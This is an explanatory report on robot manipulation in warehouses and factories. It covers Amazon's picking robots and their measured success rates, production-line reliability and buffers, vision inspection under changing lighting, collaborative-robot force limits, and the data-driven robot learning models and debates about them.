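From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a public contest for university and company teams to work on the remaining problem. In the first year, 26 teams brought robots to a conference in Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 named items from a Kiva pod without human help. The teams knew all 25 products in advance, but the organisers had chosen them to be difficult. They included items with shiny covers, soft toys, crushable biscuits and a cracker box that had to be tilted to come out. Robots gained points for correct picks, with more for picks from crowded bins, and lost points for dropping or damaging items or removing the wrong one.

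The 26 robots together picked 36 correct items, and half the teams scored nothing. A team from the Technical University of Berlin won with ten correct items and one wrong one. Results improved over the next two years.

| Contest and winner | Task | Correctly handled | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Berlin | pick 12 items | 10 in up to 20 minutes | about 30 |
| 2016, Delft | pick 12 items | 9 in 14 min 45 s | 37 |
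| 2016, Delft | stow 12 items | 11 in 7 min 10 s | 92 |
| 2017, Cartman (Australia) | stow 16 items, then pick 10 | 14 stowed, 9 picked in 27 min | 51 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the rules changed. In 2017 teams first saw half of the items 45 minutes before each run, which made recognition harder, but they could design their own storage, which made manipulation easier. Cartman's builders replaced the pod with two open boxes so their robot could reach in from above.

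According to Hernandez and colleagues, stowing went much better than picking in 2016 because a stowing robot has to empty the whole tote, so it can always take the top item first. A picking robot has to reach one particular item, which may be behind three others.

Morrison and colleagues put Cartman's speed at about 120 picks an hour, but that figure includes failed attempts. In the day-long test, the robot succeeded in 622 of 863 attempts over 7.2 hours. That is 86 successful picks an hour, little more than a fifth of the human rate. The test used only 17 products.

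Cartman won the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge with 63 per cent of its grasps succeeding in the final, because it detected most of its own errors and tried again. The eight finalists' success rates ranged from 49 to 79 per cent, and the robot with the highest rate came fourth. In a long test of Cartman, only 10 of its 241 failures needed a person to step in.

The Dutch team's robot treated every contact except the final grasp as a collision to avoid, so it gave up on items that a person would have reached by nudging aside the items around them. The team, Hernandez and colleagues, concluded that "manipulation requires contact with the environment". Amazon's engineers later built a robot on that principle.

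### Robin and Sparrow

Amazon used robot arms on parcels before loose goods because boxes and envelopes vary much less than their contents. Its Robin arm lifts parcels from a heap on a conveyor with suction cups and puts each one on a mobile robot. At first, engineers wrote rules for choosing each pick: take parcels with nothing on top, start with the highest, use as many cups as possible and grip near the middle. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) compared these rules with a model trained on past picks to predict how likely a new one was to succeed.

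In production, the rules succeeded in 92.28 per cent of attempts and the model in 93.73 per cent, with about 1.16 million attempts for each. The model therefore failed nearly a fifth less often. By 2023 Robin had already handled more than two billion parcels, so there were plenty of past picks to train the model on.

Sparrow, which Amazon introduced in 2022, handles single products before packing. At a Houston warehouse it works with Sequoia, a storage system in which mobile robots bring containers to workers. After a worker has taken out the ordered items, Sparrow gathers the leftover stock so that only full containers go back into storage. Its job should be easier than the worker's, because it does not have to pick a particular item out of a container.

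Fortune (2024) credited Sparrow with handling 200 million different products, but that figure does not measure how often picks succeed. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) covers an Amazon system that lifts loose products from piles with several suction cups. About 92 per cent of the system's recorded picks succeeded. The difficult items include heavy boxes, plush toys, clear containers, round bottles, and glassware that a bad pick can damage.

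### Vulcan

Vulcan is Amazon's system for putting goods into the fabric pods and taking them out. Hudson and colleagues describe the version that puts goods in. Workers do this more than 14 billion times a year, pushing each item past elastic bands that hold in a bin's contents.

A person takes the items out of their totes, checks them and loads them into a buffer of 32 slots beside the robot. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and software estimates how much room each bin would have if the robot pushed its contents together. One machine hooks the elastic bands aside. The main arm holds the new item between two paddles with small conveyor belts on them, pushes the old items over with a thin aluminium plank, and feeds the new one into the gap. The controller uses force sensors to detect when the plank meets resistance. The gripper does not use suction, so it avoids lifting books by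 their covers.

Observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Item did not go in, and the robot kept hold of it for another try | 9.3% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Other fault, such as an item jutting out of the bin | 0.8% |
| Item damaged | 0.2% |

The robot succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts when it put an item into free space or on top of another, but in only 67 per cent when it first had to sweep other items aside. The elastic bands caused 19 per cent of the falls, because a band that the robot has not fully cleared can shoot the item back out. Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Books accounted for another 14 per cent of the damage, typically when their pages caught on a neighbouring item and folded back.

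In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour each, 8 per cent fewer than people on the same floor, who stowed 243. Speed is no longer the main obstacle for this task. The engineers had designed the system for 300 an hour, and in a separate test a model that learned which attempts were worth making raised the rate by about 7 per cent. The comparison leaves out the person who loads the items, but one person loads three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour. That is well above what one person stows by hand, before counting the labour of picking up fallen goods and repairing machines. Hudson and colleagues named fewer drops and less damage as the priority for expansion, because a failed insertion only wastes time, while a person has to deal with a fallen item.

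Picking items from the pods is harder than stowing them because the order specifies which item to take. A stowing robot can choose among 32 items and up to 52 bins, more than 1,600 combinations, and skip any that look risky. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes a picking robot that uses a suction cup with a camera to detect whether neighbouring items are coming out too.

From January to March 2025, the picking robot received 6,561 requests that software had already judged suitable for it. It passed about 19 per cent of them to people without trying, because it could not deal with the bands or find a safe grip. It attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690. That is 91 per cent of the attempts, a better rate than in stowing, but only 71.5 per cent of the requests. The figures come from an early installation, which Amazon had begun only the previous October.

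### Blue Jay

In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a set of robot arms that picked, stowed and consolidated goods at one station instead of three. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), on Amazon's website, reports that the system was already being tested at a site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75 per cent of the types of items Amazon stores. Engineers had tested dozens of prototypes in simulation and taken Blue Jay from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for the earlier robots Robin and Sparrow.

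On 25 February 2026, four months later, Amazon added a note to the same page that it was "no longer utilizing Blue Jay in operations". It kept the underlying technology for other uses. Amazon gave no reason, which may have been cost, reliability or a change of plan. Simulation had evidently helped Amazon build a working machine faster, but that did not ensure the machine would be worth keeping.

### What share robots can handle, and what happens to the rest

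Amazon's engineers designed the stowing version of Vulcan to handle 80 per cent of the items in a warehouse, and the company said Blue Jay should be able to handle 75 per cent of item types. But people still do most of Amazon's picking and stowing, because the company has so few robotic arms.

Amazon also assigns Vulcan only the top rows of shelves, about eight feet (2.4 metres) up, where workers need a step ladder, and the bins just above the floor. People work at the comfortable heights in between. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, human stowers would work 4.5 per cent faster overall because they could stop climbing. With the work divided this way, a robot that fails on a fifth of all products can still be useful.

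At the stowing station, the person who loads the robots sets aside liquids and other unsuitable goods. If a robot fails to stow an item, the item returns to the buffer, and the robot tries another bin or leaves it for people to stow by hand. Dropped items need a person's attention immediately. A failed pick is harder to handle because the order still has to go out. The software releases the shelving pod and reassigns the request, and a mobile robot carries the pod to a workstation with a human picker. These extra trips can add to congestion on the floor.

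Amazon is still expanding its use of robotic arms, and in mid-2026 it expected to more than double their number within the year. Vulcan's rollout is slower. Hogg (2025) reported in Fortune that more sites in the United States and Germany would get it in 2026, with a worldwide rollout to follow, and Dresser now expects wider use in 2027. Robots that move standard containers are easier to deploy. Proteus, which pushes carts around loading docks, works at 25 American sites, and Amazon plans to bring a robot that handles totes to 15 European sites by 2027 after a pilot in Barcelona, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

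Vulcan's developers want to screen requests more accurately, so that fewer pods travel to a robot that cannot empty them. Stricter screening will save trips by sending more of the picking straight to people, unless the robots also learn to handle more of the difficult items.

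## Speed, failures and safety on a working line

In a warehouse, software can leave a risky item for a person, but each station on a production line has to finish every unit within its cycle time, before the next one arrives. A short demonstration is a poor test of whether a machine can do that. A robot that succeeds on 99 per cent of picks will get through a 20-pick demonstration without a mistake 82 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds on 99.9 per cent will do so 98 per cent of the time, so an audience can hardly tell them apart. A buyer would have to watch about 300 consecutive picks without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be equally sure that it is below 0.1 per cent.

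### One failure in a hundred

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot makes 600 picks per hour of running time and a person needs two minutes to clear each failure.

| Success rate | Interventions per running hour | Person's time per running hour | Robots one person could tend, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 99% | 6 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 (one every 100 minutes) | 1.2 minutes | 50 |

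At 95 per cent the robot saves no labour, because it needs one person's full attention. Even at 99 per cent, if it stands still during each intervention, 600 picks take 72 minutes, which cuts its output to 500 an hour. The last column is optimistic, since two robots sometimes fail at once and one has to wait. The person also gets little other work done when interrupted about every ten minutes.

### Twenty stations in a row

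Engineers describe a machine's reliability by its mean time between failures, which is its running time divided by the number of failures, and by the average time a repair takes. Together these give its availability, the share of time it is able to work:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A station that runs for 495 minutes on average and then stops for five is available 99 per cent of the time. If 20 such stations form a line and any stop halts all of them, the line runs 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). A line of 50 stations would run about 61 per cent of the time.

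A buffer is a space between two stations that holds part-finished units, and it limits the effect of a stoppage. *Performance evaluation of a production line operated under an echelon buffer policy* (2019) explains that a buffer lets the two stations work independently as long as it is neither full nor empty. If the first station stops, the second can keep working on the stored units, and if the second stops, the first can keep working until the buffer is full. Quicker repairs also help.

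| Illustrative line of 20 stations | Output as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| No buffers, five-minute stops | 82% |
| One very large buffer in the middle | 90% |
| No buffers, stops of two and a half minutes | 90% |
| No buffers, one-minute stops | 96% |
| Very large buffers between all stations | 99% |

Halving the repair time thus helps as much as a very large buffer in the middle of the line, and takes up no floor space. In a car plant making one car a minute, a half-full buffer with ten places covers a five-minute stop on either side. Buffers of that size between all 20 stations would need 190 places, or more than a kilometre of conveyor at six metres a car. Buffers also add the cost of holding stock and lengthen the time that parts spend in the line (*Operations & Supply Chain Management*, 2025).

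In the late 1980s, General Motors began studying the output of its production lines. In *General Motors Increases Its Production Throughput* (2006), Alden, Burns and colleagues describe how the company collected live data from the plant floor and used algorithms to find bottlenecks and decide where to put buffers. They put the savings and extra revenue at more than $2.1 billion across over 30 vehicle plants in ten countries.

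Robot arms seldom break down. Sanneman and colleagues report that industrial robots typically run for up to 16,000 hours without failure, and some products for 80,000, or about nine years of continuous work. These figures count machine breakdowns but not dropped or misplaced parts. A picking robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs a person's help every ten minutes on average, even if its motors last for years.

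### How much real equipment produces

Overall equipment effectiveness is a machine's good output as a share of what it could have made in the planned time at full speed. It equals availability (the share of planned time the machine runs) multiplied by performance (actual speed as a share of the intended speed) and quality (the share of units without defects). A station designed to make one part a minute could make 480 parts in a 480-minute shift. If stops take up 60 minutes, its availability is 87.5 per cent. If it makes 340 parts in the other 420 minutes, its performance is 81 per cent, and if 323 of those parts are good, its quality is 95 per cent. Its overall effectiveness is then 323 / 480, or 67 per cent, even though each of the three shares is above 80 per cent.

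Most real equipment scores lower. *Handling of production disturbances in the manufacturing industry* lists Swedish and other studies from the 1990s with values of 55 to 60 per cent, and one from 2004 with 40 to 60 per cent. *Identification of maintenance improvement potential using OEE assessment* (Ylipää, Skoogh and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 51.5 per cent in data from 98 Swedish companies between 2006 and 2012. Losses of operational efficiency, such as idling and slow running, reduced the result most, ahead of losses of availability. Not all companies calculate the measure the same way, so comparisons between them are rough.

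Many managers aim for an overall equipment effectiveness of 85 per cent, a "world-class" target that goes back to a 1984 book by Seiichi Nakajima. Evocon, which sells monitoring software, thinks many companies would do better to focus on improving their own score. Still, a factory that moved from 51.5 to 85 per cent would make about two thirds more with its existing machines, if it could sell the goods. Engineers could work on that improvement instead of installing a new robot, which would add one more station that can stop.

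### Cameras in changing light

Sanneman and colleagues found that vision systems often worked well in research settings and then failed in various ways in factories. A change in lighting could stop all production. One large manufacturer told them that "every minute that a robot is not moving is money out the window", and that this made companies wary of technology whose robustness was unclear.

Automatic inspection offers the best measurements of the problem. Defects are rare, so most inspection programs learn only from pictures of good parts and flag whatever looks different. Researchers usually score a program by the chance that it rates a random defective part as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The leading programs score above 99.9 per cent on the best-known set of laboratory photographs, taken under controlled conditions.

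In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel ran eight such programs on harder material. On 5,000 pictures of one product from a real production line, with more than 20 kinds of defect, the best program scored 88 per cent and the worst 58. The researchers also calculated that a program letting through no more than 2 per cent of the bad parts could clear, at best, little more than a quarter of the good ones.

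They then added noise, blur, shadows and shifts of colour and perspective to the test pictures from three collections. The program that coped best fell from 91.6 to 74.4 per cent, and another fell from 90.7 to 48.6, no better than guessing. These artificial changes may be harsher than what happens in a factory. In photographs of aero-engine blades under real changes of light, background and camera angle, the best program lost only three points, though another lost 17. Baitieva and colleagues trace the weakness to the basic design, because a program built to detect the smallest departure from its training pictures will also react to a change in lighting.

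Factory conditions change gradually as well as suddenly. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) lists temperature, humidity, tool wear and new batches of material among the causes. It gives the example of a plant inspecting magnetic tiles, where daylight changes with the seasons and the sensor degrades. A system that passes its acceptance test in June may therefore raise false alarms in December, even if nobody has changed it.

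Newer tests include such changes deliberately. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that, on a collection with varied lighting, one program's score for locating defects dropped by 51.1 per cent under mixed light. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested a more recent model on the same collection and found that underexposed pictures lowered its scores while overexposed ones made little difference, though some of the comparisons rested on as few as four normal images. *SPARC* (2026) recalibrates a program with a few pictures from each new lot of parts. This brought broad gains where the test pictures differed in lighting or viewpoint by design, and small, mixed changes elsewhere. Many factories take the simpler precaution of putting the camera under a hood with its own lamps, another case of building a structured environment.

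### Why a robot beside people moves slowly

A conventional robot works inside a fence because its controller replays a stored path even if someone is standing in the way. Fences take up floor space and keep workers from sharing a task with the robot. A collaborative robot is an arm designed to work near people without a fence. These arms are usually light, and many have sensors that detect collisions.

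Safety standards limit the speed of these robots and the force with which they may touch a person. The reason is mechanical. If an arm hits someone, the body gives way like a spring until it has absorbed the energy of the movement, and the peak force is roughly

force = speed × √(stiffness of the body × moving mass)

An arm with an illustrative moving mass of 4 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre would press with a force of about 630 newtons at 2 metres a second and about 160 newtons at 0.5 metres a second. If the permitted limit were 160 newtons, the robot would have to run at a quarter of the faster speed. A heavier load would slow it further, since four times the moving mass doubles the force at the same speed.

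The shape of the surface that touches a person matters too. According to the safety consultancy IBF Solutions, force limits usually govern contact with broad surfaces such as the robot's arm, while pressure limits matter more for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that a robot's safety depends on the task it is performing. A robot that is harmless with an empty gripper can cut someone when it carries sheet metal.

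The main international standard, ISO 10218, has followed the same reasoning since its revision in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, from design and integration to maintenance and disposal (ISO, 2025). The revision incorporated the rules for collaborative uses, which had been in a separate technical document. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it also introduced two classes of robot, a test of maximum force for the first class, and cybersecurity requirements. The component maker IDEC points out that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and program, can now count as collaborative. A buyer therefore has to assess the safety of the whole application, not just the arm.

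Lower speed lengthens the cycle. A large manufacturer of consumer products told Sanneman and colleagues that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics". Suppose a robot carries a part one metre, returns, and needs two seconds to grip and release. At 2 metres a second, ignoring acceleration, the cycle takes three seconds and the robot handles 1,200 parts an hour. At 0.5 metres a second, it takes six seconds and handles 600. The three extra seconds may not matter in final assembly, where a station has about a minute, but they would rule the robot out beside a fast packing machine.

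Laser scanners and light curtains can get around the limit by letting the robot run fast and slowing or stopping it when someone approaches, provided the person is still far enough away. If someone walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot needs half a second to react and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, and a fast arm may travel more than half a metre. The robot therefore needs a clear zone of about a metre and a half, so people cannot work within arm's reach of it while it runs at full speed. Each person who walks past also reduces output, so some companies keep their cages.

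### How common collaborative robots are

Suppliers sold more than 64,500 collaborative robots in 2024, 13 per cent more than the year before and nearly 12 per cent of all new industrial robots, according to IFR figures in Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*. In North America, the industry association A3 counted orders for 7,212 collaborative robots in 2025. They made up 19.6 per cent of the robots ordered but 10.7 per cent of their value, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026). A collaborative robot thus cost about $33,000 on average, roughly half the price of the other robots. In the last quarter of 2025, collaborative robots' share of orders rose to 28.6 per cent.

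Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30* reports that China took 54.7 per cent of these shipments in 2025, up from 28.9 per cent in 2018, and that the market researcher Interact Analysis expects world shipments to grow by 17.3 per cent a year until 2030. China's share of revenue was 35 per cent, so the average arm sold there for less than half the average price elsewhere.

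Sales figures do not show how many of these robots share a workspace with people. Sanneman and colleagues found some companies using them like conventional robots. Where people and robots did work together, the robot mostly slowed or stopped while a worker collected finished parts, and the two rarely handled the same workpiece at once. Many buyers probably choose these robots for their price and easy programming.

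### Where failure is cheap

A robot with a modest success rate can still be useful if it recovers from failures by itself. Suppose it makes 600 attempts an hour, fails in 10 per cent of them, and detects and clears 99 per cent of those failures without help. It still handles 540 items an hour, and a person has to step in 0.6 times an hour, as often as with a robot that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time but never recovers by itself. Cartman, which won Amazon's 2017 contest, recovered from most of its failures by itself.

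Machines that work in parallel also tolerate faults. If each of 100 mobile robots is available 95 per cent of the time, the warehouse keeps about 95 per cent of its transport capacity. A line of twenty linked stations with the same availability and no buffers would run only 36 per cent of the time. This difference helps explain why vehicles that carry shelves have spread faster in warehouses than robots have in final assembly.

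A robot that loads a machine tool unattended overnight may jam after four hours on average, but a workshop that used to close in the evening still gains four hours of cutting. The cell needs a reliable way to stop so that a jam does not damage the machine.

An inspection program can clear the parts it rates least likely to be defective and leave the rest to people. On one set of industrial camera images, the best program that Baitieva and colleagues tested could clear 71.5 per cent of the good parts while missing 2 per cent of the bad ones. In a plant that makes 10,000 parts a day, 100 of them defective, people would then check about 2,900 parts, and the program would miss two bad ones. Human inspectors also miss defects, and can miss up to a quarter of certain kinds. A maker of interior trim might well accept two missed defects a day, but a maker of brake parts probably would not.

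## Robots that learn from data

A conventional robot replays a path that a programmer has stored, so a factory has to keep everything around it in place. Several companies now build robots that use a neural network to compute their movements from camera images. Engineers adjust the network's millions or billions of numbers until its output fits a large set of recorded examples, instead of writing rules for it. If a towel is crumpled in a way nobody foresaw, the robot can still look for the towel's corners. Amazon's Robin arm already uses a trained model to choose where to grip a parcel, and the newer systems learn the movement as well.

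### From demonstrations to movements

Most training begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, often by moving a copy of its arms that the robot's own arms follow. A computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of operators repeating an action of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times.

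A network called a vision-language-action model then learns to map images and a written instruction to movements. The American start-up Physical Intelligence makes one of the best-documented models of this kind. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a network that takes in up to four camera views, some frames from the past few seconds, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". On most of the company's robots, the network outputs 50 small movements at a time, enough for one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the network computes the next batch from newer images.

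According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company started with an open Google model that had four billion parameters and had already learned from text and pictures. It then added a smaller network of 860 million parameters to control the robot's movements.

The movement part has to cope with demonstrations that disagree. If one operator reaches around a cup on the left and another on the right, a network that learned the average would knock the cup over. The designers therefore mix each recorded movement with random noise:

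mixture = η × recorded movement + (1 − η) × noise

Here η is a number between 0 and 1. The network learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the recorded movement. To produce a movement, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it in each of five steps, ending with one definite movement to the left or right.

### Practice with rewards

A robot trained only by imitation can do no better than its demonstrators. Its errors also build up, because a slightly wrong movement puts it in a position that no operator recorded, where its next movement is likely to be worse. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) added practice. The robot attempted a task many times, a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

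The reward is −1 for every time step until the task is finished and a large penalty for a failure, so the best score goes to the quickest success. A second network learns from the recorded attempts to estimate how much time remains. Those estimates show which movements helped:

gain = time left before the movement − time spent on it − time left afterwards

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 60 seconds left. It spends one second gripping a sleeve, and the estimate falls to 55. The gain is 60 − 1 − 55 = 4 seconds. The researchers labelled movements with more than a certain gain as good and the others as poor, but labelled every human correction as good. They trained the network on all the movements and their labels, then had it produce only good ones.

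For T-shirts and shorts, four robots shared 300 practice attempts in each of two rounds. Each attempt had to finish within 200 seconds, so a round took at most about 17 robot-hours. Output rose by half. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts a round, and output first fell and then doubled. Practice roughly halved failures on the hardest tasks, but it still took a lot of labour, because people had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene.

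### Why simulation suits walking better than handling

Robots can also practise in simulation, where falls do no damage. A computer that simulates 4,000 walking robots at normal speed gathers 4,000 hours of practice, nearly half a year, in one hour. Engineers vary the friction, the slope of the ground and the robot's weight, and shove the simulated robots at random, so that real conditions probably lie within the range the robots have practised in.

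A walking robot can tolerate the remaining errors. It touches only the ground, which hardly bends or moves, and its motion depends mostly on its own weight and motors, which the designers know. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the robot can correct for it at the next step.

Handling objects leaves less room for error, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). The contacts between a gripper and an object keep changing, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of the surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. When a stiff arm pushes a peg into a hole, a misalignment of half a millimetre produces a force of 100 newtons, so a simulation that misplaces the hole by that much gets the force completely wrong. A robot trained in that simulation may learn a grip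 that works only because of the error. Goldberg calls physically accurate simulation of handling a "Grand Challenge".

### A gap of 100,000 years

Without good simulation, developers need recordings of real handling, and those are scarce. Goldberg compares them with the text and pictures used to train large language models, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data. He concluded that, at the current pace, a general-purpose robot trained on a comparable amount would arrive in 100,000 years. The 100,000-year estimate for the language-model data comes from a researcher at Physical Intelligence, a company whose strategy relies on data.

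Goldberg thinks internet video does not make up for the shortage of robot training data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional images.

Goldberg believes that learning from data will eventually prevail, but he doubts that it will do so soon. For the next few years he recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, in which separate, testable modules calculate positions, paths and forces from geometry and physics. Companies can start earning money from robots built this way, and the robots can collect data as they work. His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that sells parcel-sorting machines. In four years its machines handled more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data.

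Those figures come to about 520 parcels per hour of robot time. Goldberg writes that a robot drops a parcel a few times an hour, and three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. Twenty-two years of data were enough for one task with varied objects and an unchanging workplace, so a factory that wants a robot for one job may never need 100,000 years of data.

The extrapolation also depends heavily on how fast data is collected. Generalist, another American start-up, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of handling data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would reach 100,000 years in about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years. Much of this data comes from devices that people hold or wear while they work, rather than from robots. This makes collection much cheaper, but the network must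 then account for the differences between a hand and a gripper.

Factory data are harder to get than kitchen data. According to a July 2026 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, manufacturing has no large public pool of recordings, so robot makers have to persuade manufacturers to share theirs. Data from most existing robots would add little anyway, because each robot repeats the same weld or spray path.

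### What video leaves out

Brooks objects instead that the usual recordings are of the wrong kind, however many there are. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now builds wheeled warehouse robots. In 2025 he criticised two makers of humanoid robots, Figure and Tesla, for planning to teach their machines mainly from video. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts or picked things up.

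The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A video of her first attempt would show how her fingers moved but not what she felt.

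Brooks argues that the success of machine learning with speech, images and text does not show that the same approach will work for robots, because engineers already had ways to record all three that preserved the information people need. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener must hear to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

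The woman did light the match with numb fingertips, which suggests that some manual tasks can be done without touch. Amin and colleagues' robots had no touch sensors, only three cameras and readings of the joint and gripper positions, but they ground coffee, locked the filter holder into an espresso machine and served a double shot in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Cameras on the wrists can show a gripper slipping or cloth stretching, which partly makes up for the lack of touch.

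Brooks also relied on Holson's list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's hand. Three months later Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved a series of such challenges by further training its latest model. *π0.7* later reported that a single general model had done some of them, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

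His argument is stronger for work that needs precision. Holson estimated from videos that robots taught by demonstration are precise to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough for handling towels but not for connecting the plugs in a car's wiring harness.

### The case for scale

In May 2025 six roboticists publicly debated in Atlanta whether data will solve robotics (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*; Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025, *Data will solve robotics and automation*). Those who expect scale to be enough point first to speech recognition, image labelling and language, where general methods with more data overtook systems that experts had spent years building their knowledge into. Goldberg and Brooks both accept that this happened. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on the blog itcanthink, adds that access to data is changing robotics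 whichever side is right.

Direct evidence comes from tests that vary only the data. For *π0.7*, the researchers sorted their laundry recordings by speed and quality and trained eight models, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent or all of the recordings, each with and without quality labels. With labels, the robot improved with every addition, even though the added recordings were worse, but without labels, more data could reduce its performance. The company could therefore use failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations that developers used to throw away.

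The variety of the data mattered as well as the quantity. The researchers trained one model without the fifth of their data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on short tasks for which they had collected no data. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence also reported that robots began to learn from videos of people as its models grew, an approach that Brooks and Goldberg distrust.

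Generalist found that the error in predicting movements fell by a constant proportion each time the data doubled. Improvement on this pattern never stops, but it can be slow. If each doubling removed a fifth of a robot's failures, cutting the failure rate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take almost 21 doublings, or over a million times as much data. Failures have fallen faster than that. In April 2026 Generalist reported an average success rate of 99 per cent on a set of repetitive tasks, against 64 per cent for earlier models, with about an hour of robot data per task.

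The best results so far come from training on a large, varied body of data and then on the particular task. Practice can also remove a specific fault with little data. In a test with a single T-shirt, Amin and colleagues' robot often folded the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it got the fold right 97 per cent of the time.

### The strongest results so far

A robot's success rate means little without the test conditions, because repeating a practised task in the same room is easier than doing a new task, handling new objects or working in a new building.

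In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a model that controls a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The Chinese site Sina reports that it succeeded in removing a light bulb 92 per cent of the time (新浪网, 2026, *谷歌DeepMind推出Gemini Robotics 2 实现全身控制拆灯泡成功率92%*). On 10 November, the company introduced the next version, which it called its most capable vision-language-action model (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The Chinese site Phoenix reports that in company tests on more than 200 tasks, the new model worked 20 to 30 per cent faster than its predecessor, and that it succeeded 96 per cent of the time on a Mercedes production line (凤凰网, 2026, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*).

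| Robot model | Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | fold T-shirts and shorts | over 90% | after practice, within 200 seconds |
| Amin and colleagues | fold a cardboard box | about 90% | after practice, within 600 seconds |
| *π0.7* | fold a shirt | 80% | familiar task, but no folding data from this robot |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | remove a light bulb | 92% | humanoid robot |
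| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | close a toolbox lid | 93% | earlier model: 0% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | take a mug off a hook | 75% | earlier model: 29% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 52% | earlier model: 0% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | car parts at Mercedes | 96% | production line |

The shirt test is the most informative about new settings. Physical Intelligence collected all its folding data on small, light arms, then ran the model on two much heavier industrial arms. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the heavy arms, tried the task by remote control and succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The robot changed its grip to suit the bigger arms. If this carries over to other tasks, firms can collect demonstrations on cheap arms and use them on industrial ones.

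*π0.7* also followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than earlier models did, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Its success rates are often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data and between 60 and 80 per cent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are really new because the training data is so large.

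Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a shorter account on its website, illustrates both points with an air fryer. When told only to load a sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. However, the researchers later found two training episodes in which a robot had closed an air fryer. According to a researcher quoted by Business Ghana, half an hour spent rewording the instructions in an early experiment raised the success rate from 5 to 95 per cent.

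Models do worse in comparisons run by other developers. *LM-X* (2026) tested three models on seven tasks with four kinds of robot, using 20 trials per task and the same number of demonstrations for each model. Its own model succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials, Nvidia's in 50.7 and π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, in 36.4. Developers have an interest in their own model, and 20 trials is a small sample. A robot that succeeds 15 times out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 51 and 91 per cent. But the ranking suggests that a model that does well on its maker's robots can struggle on unfamiliar ones, even after training.

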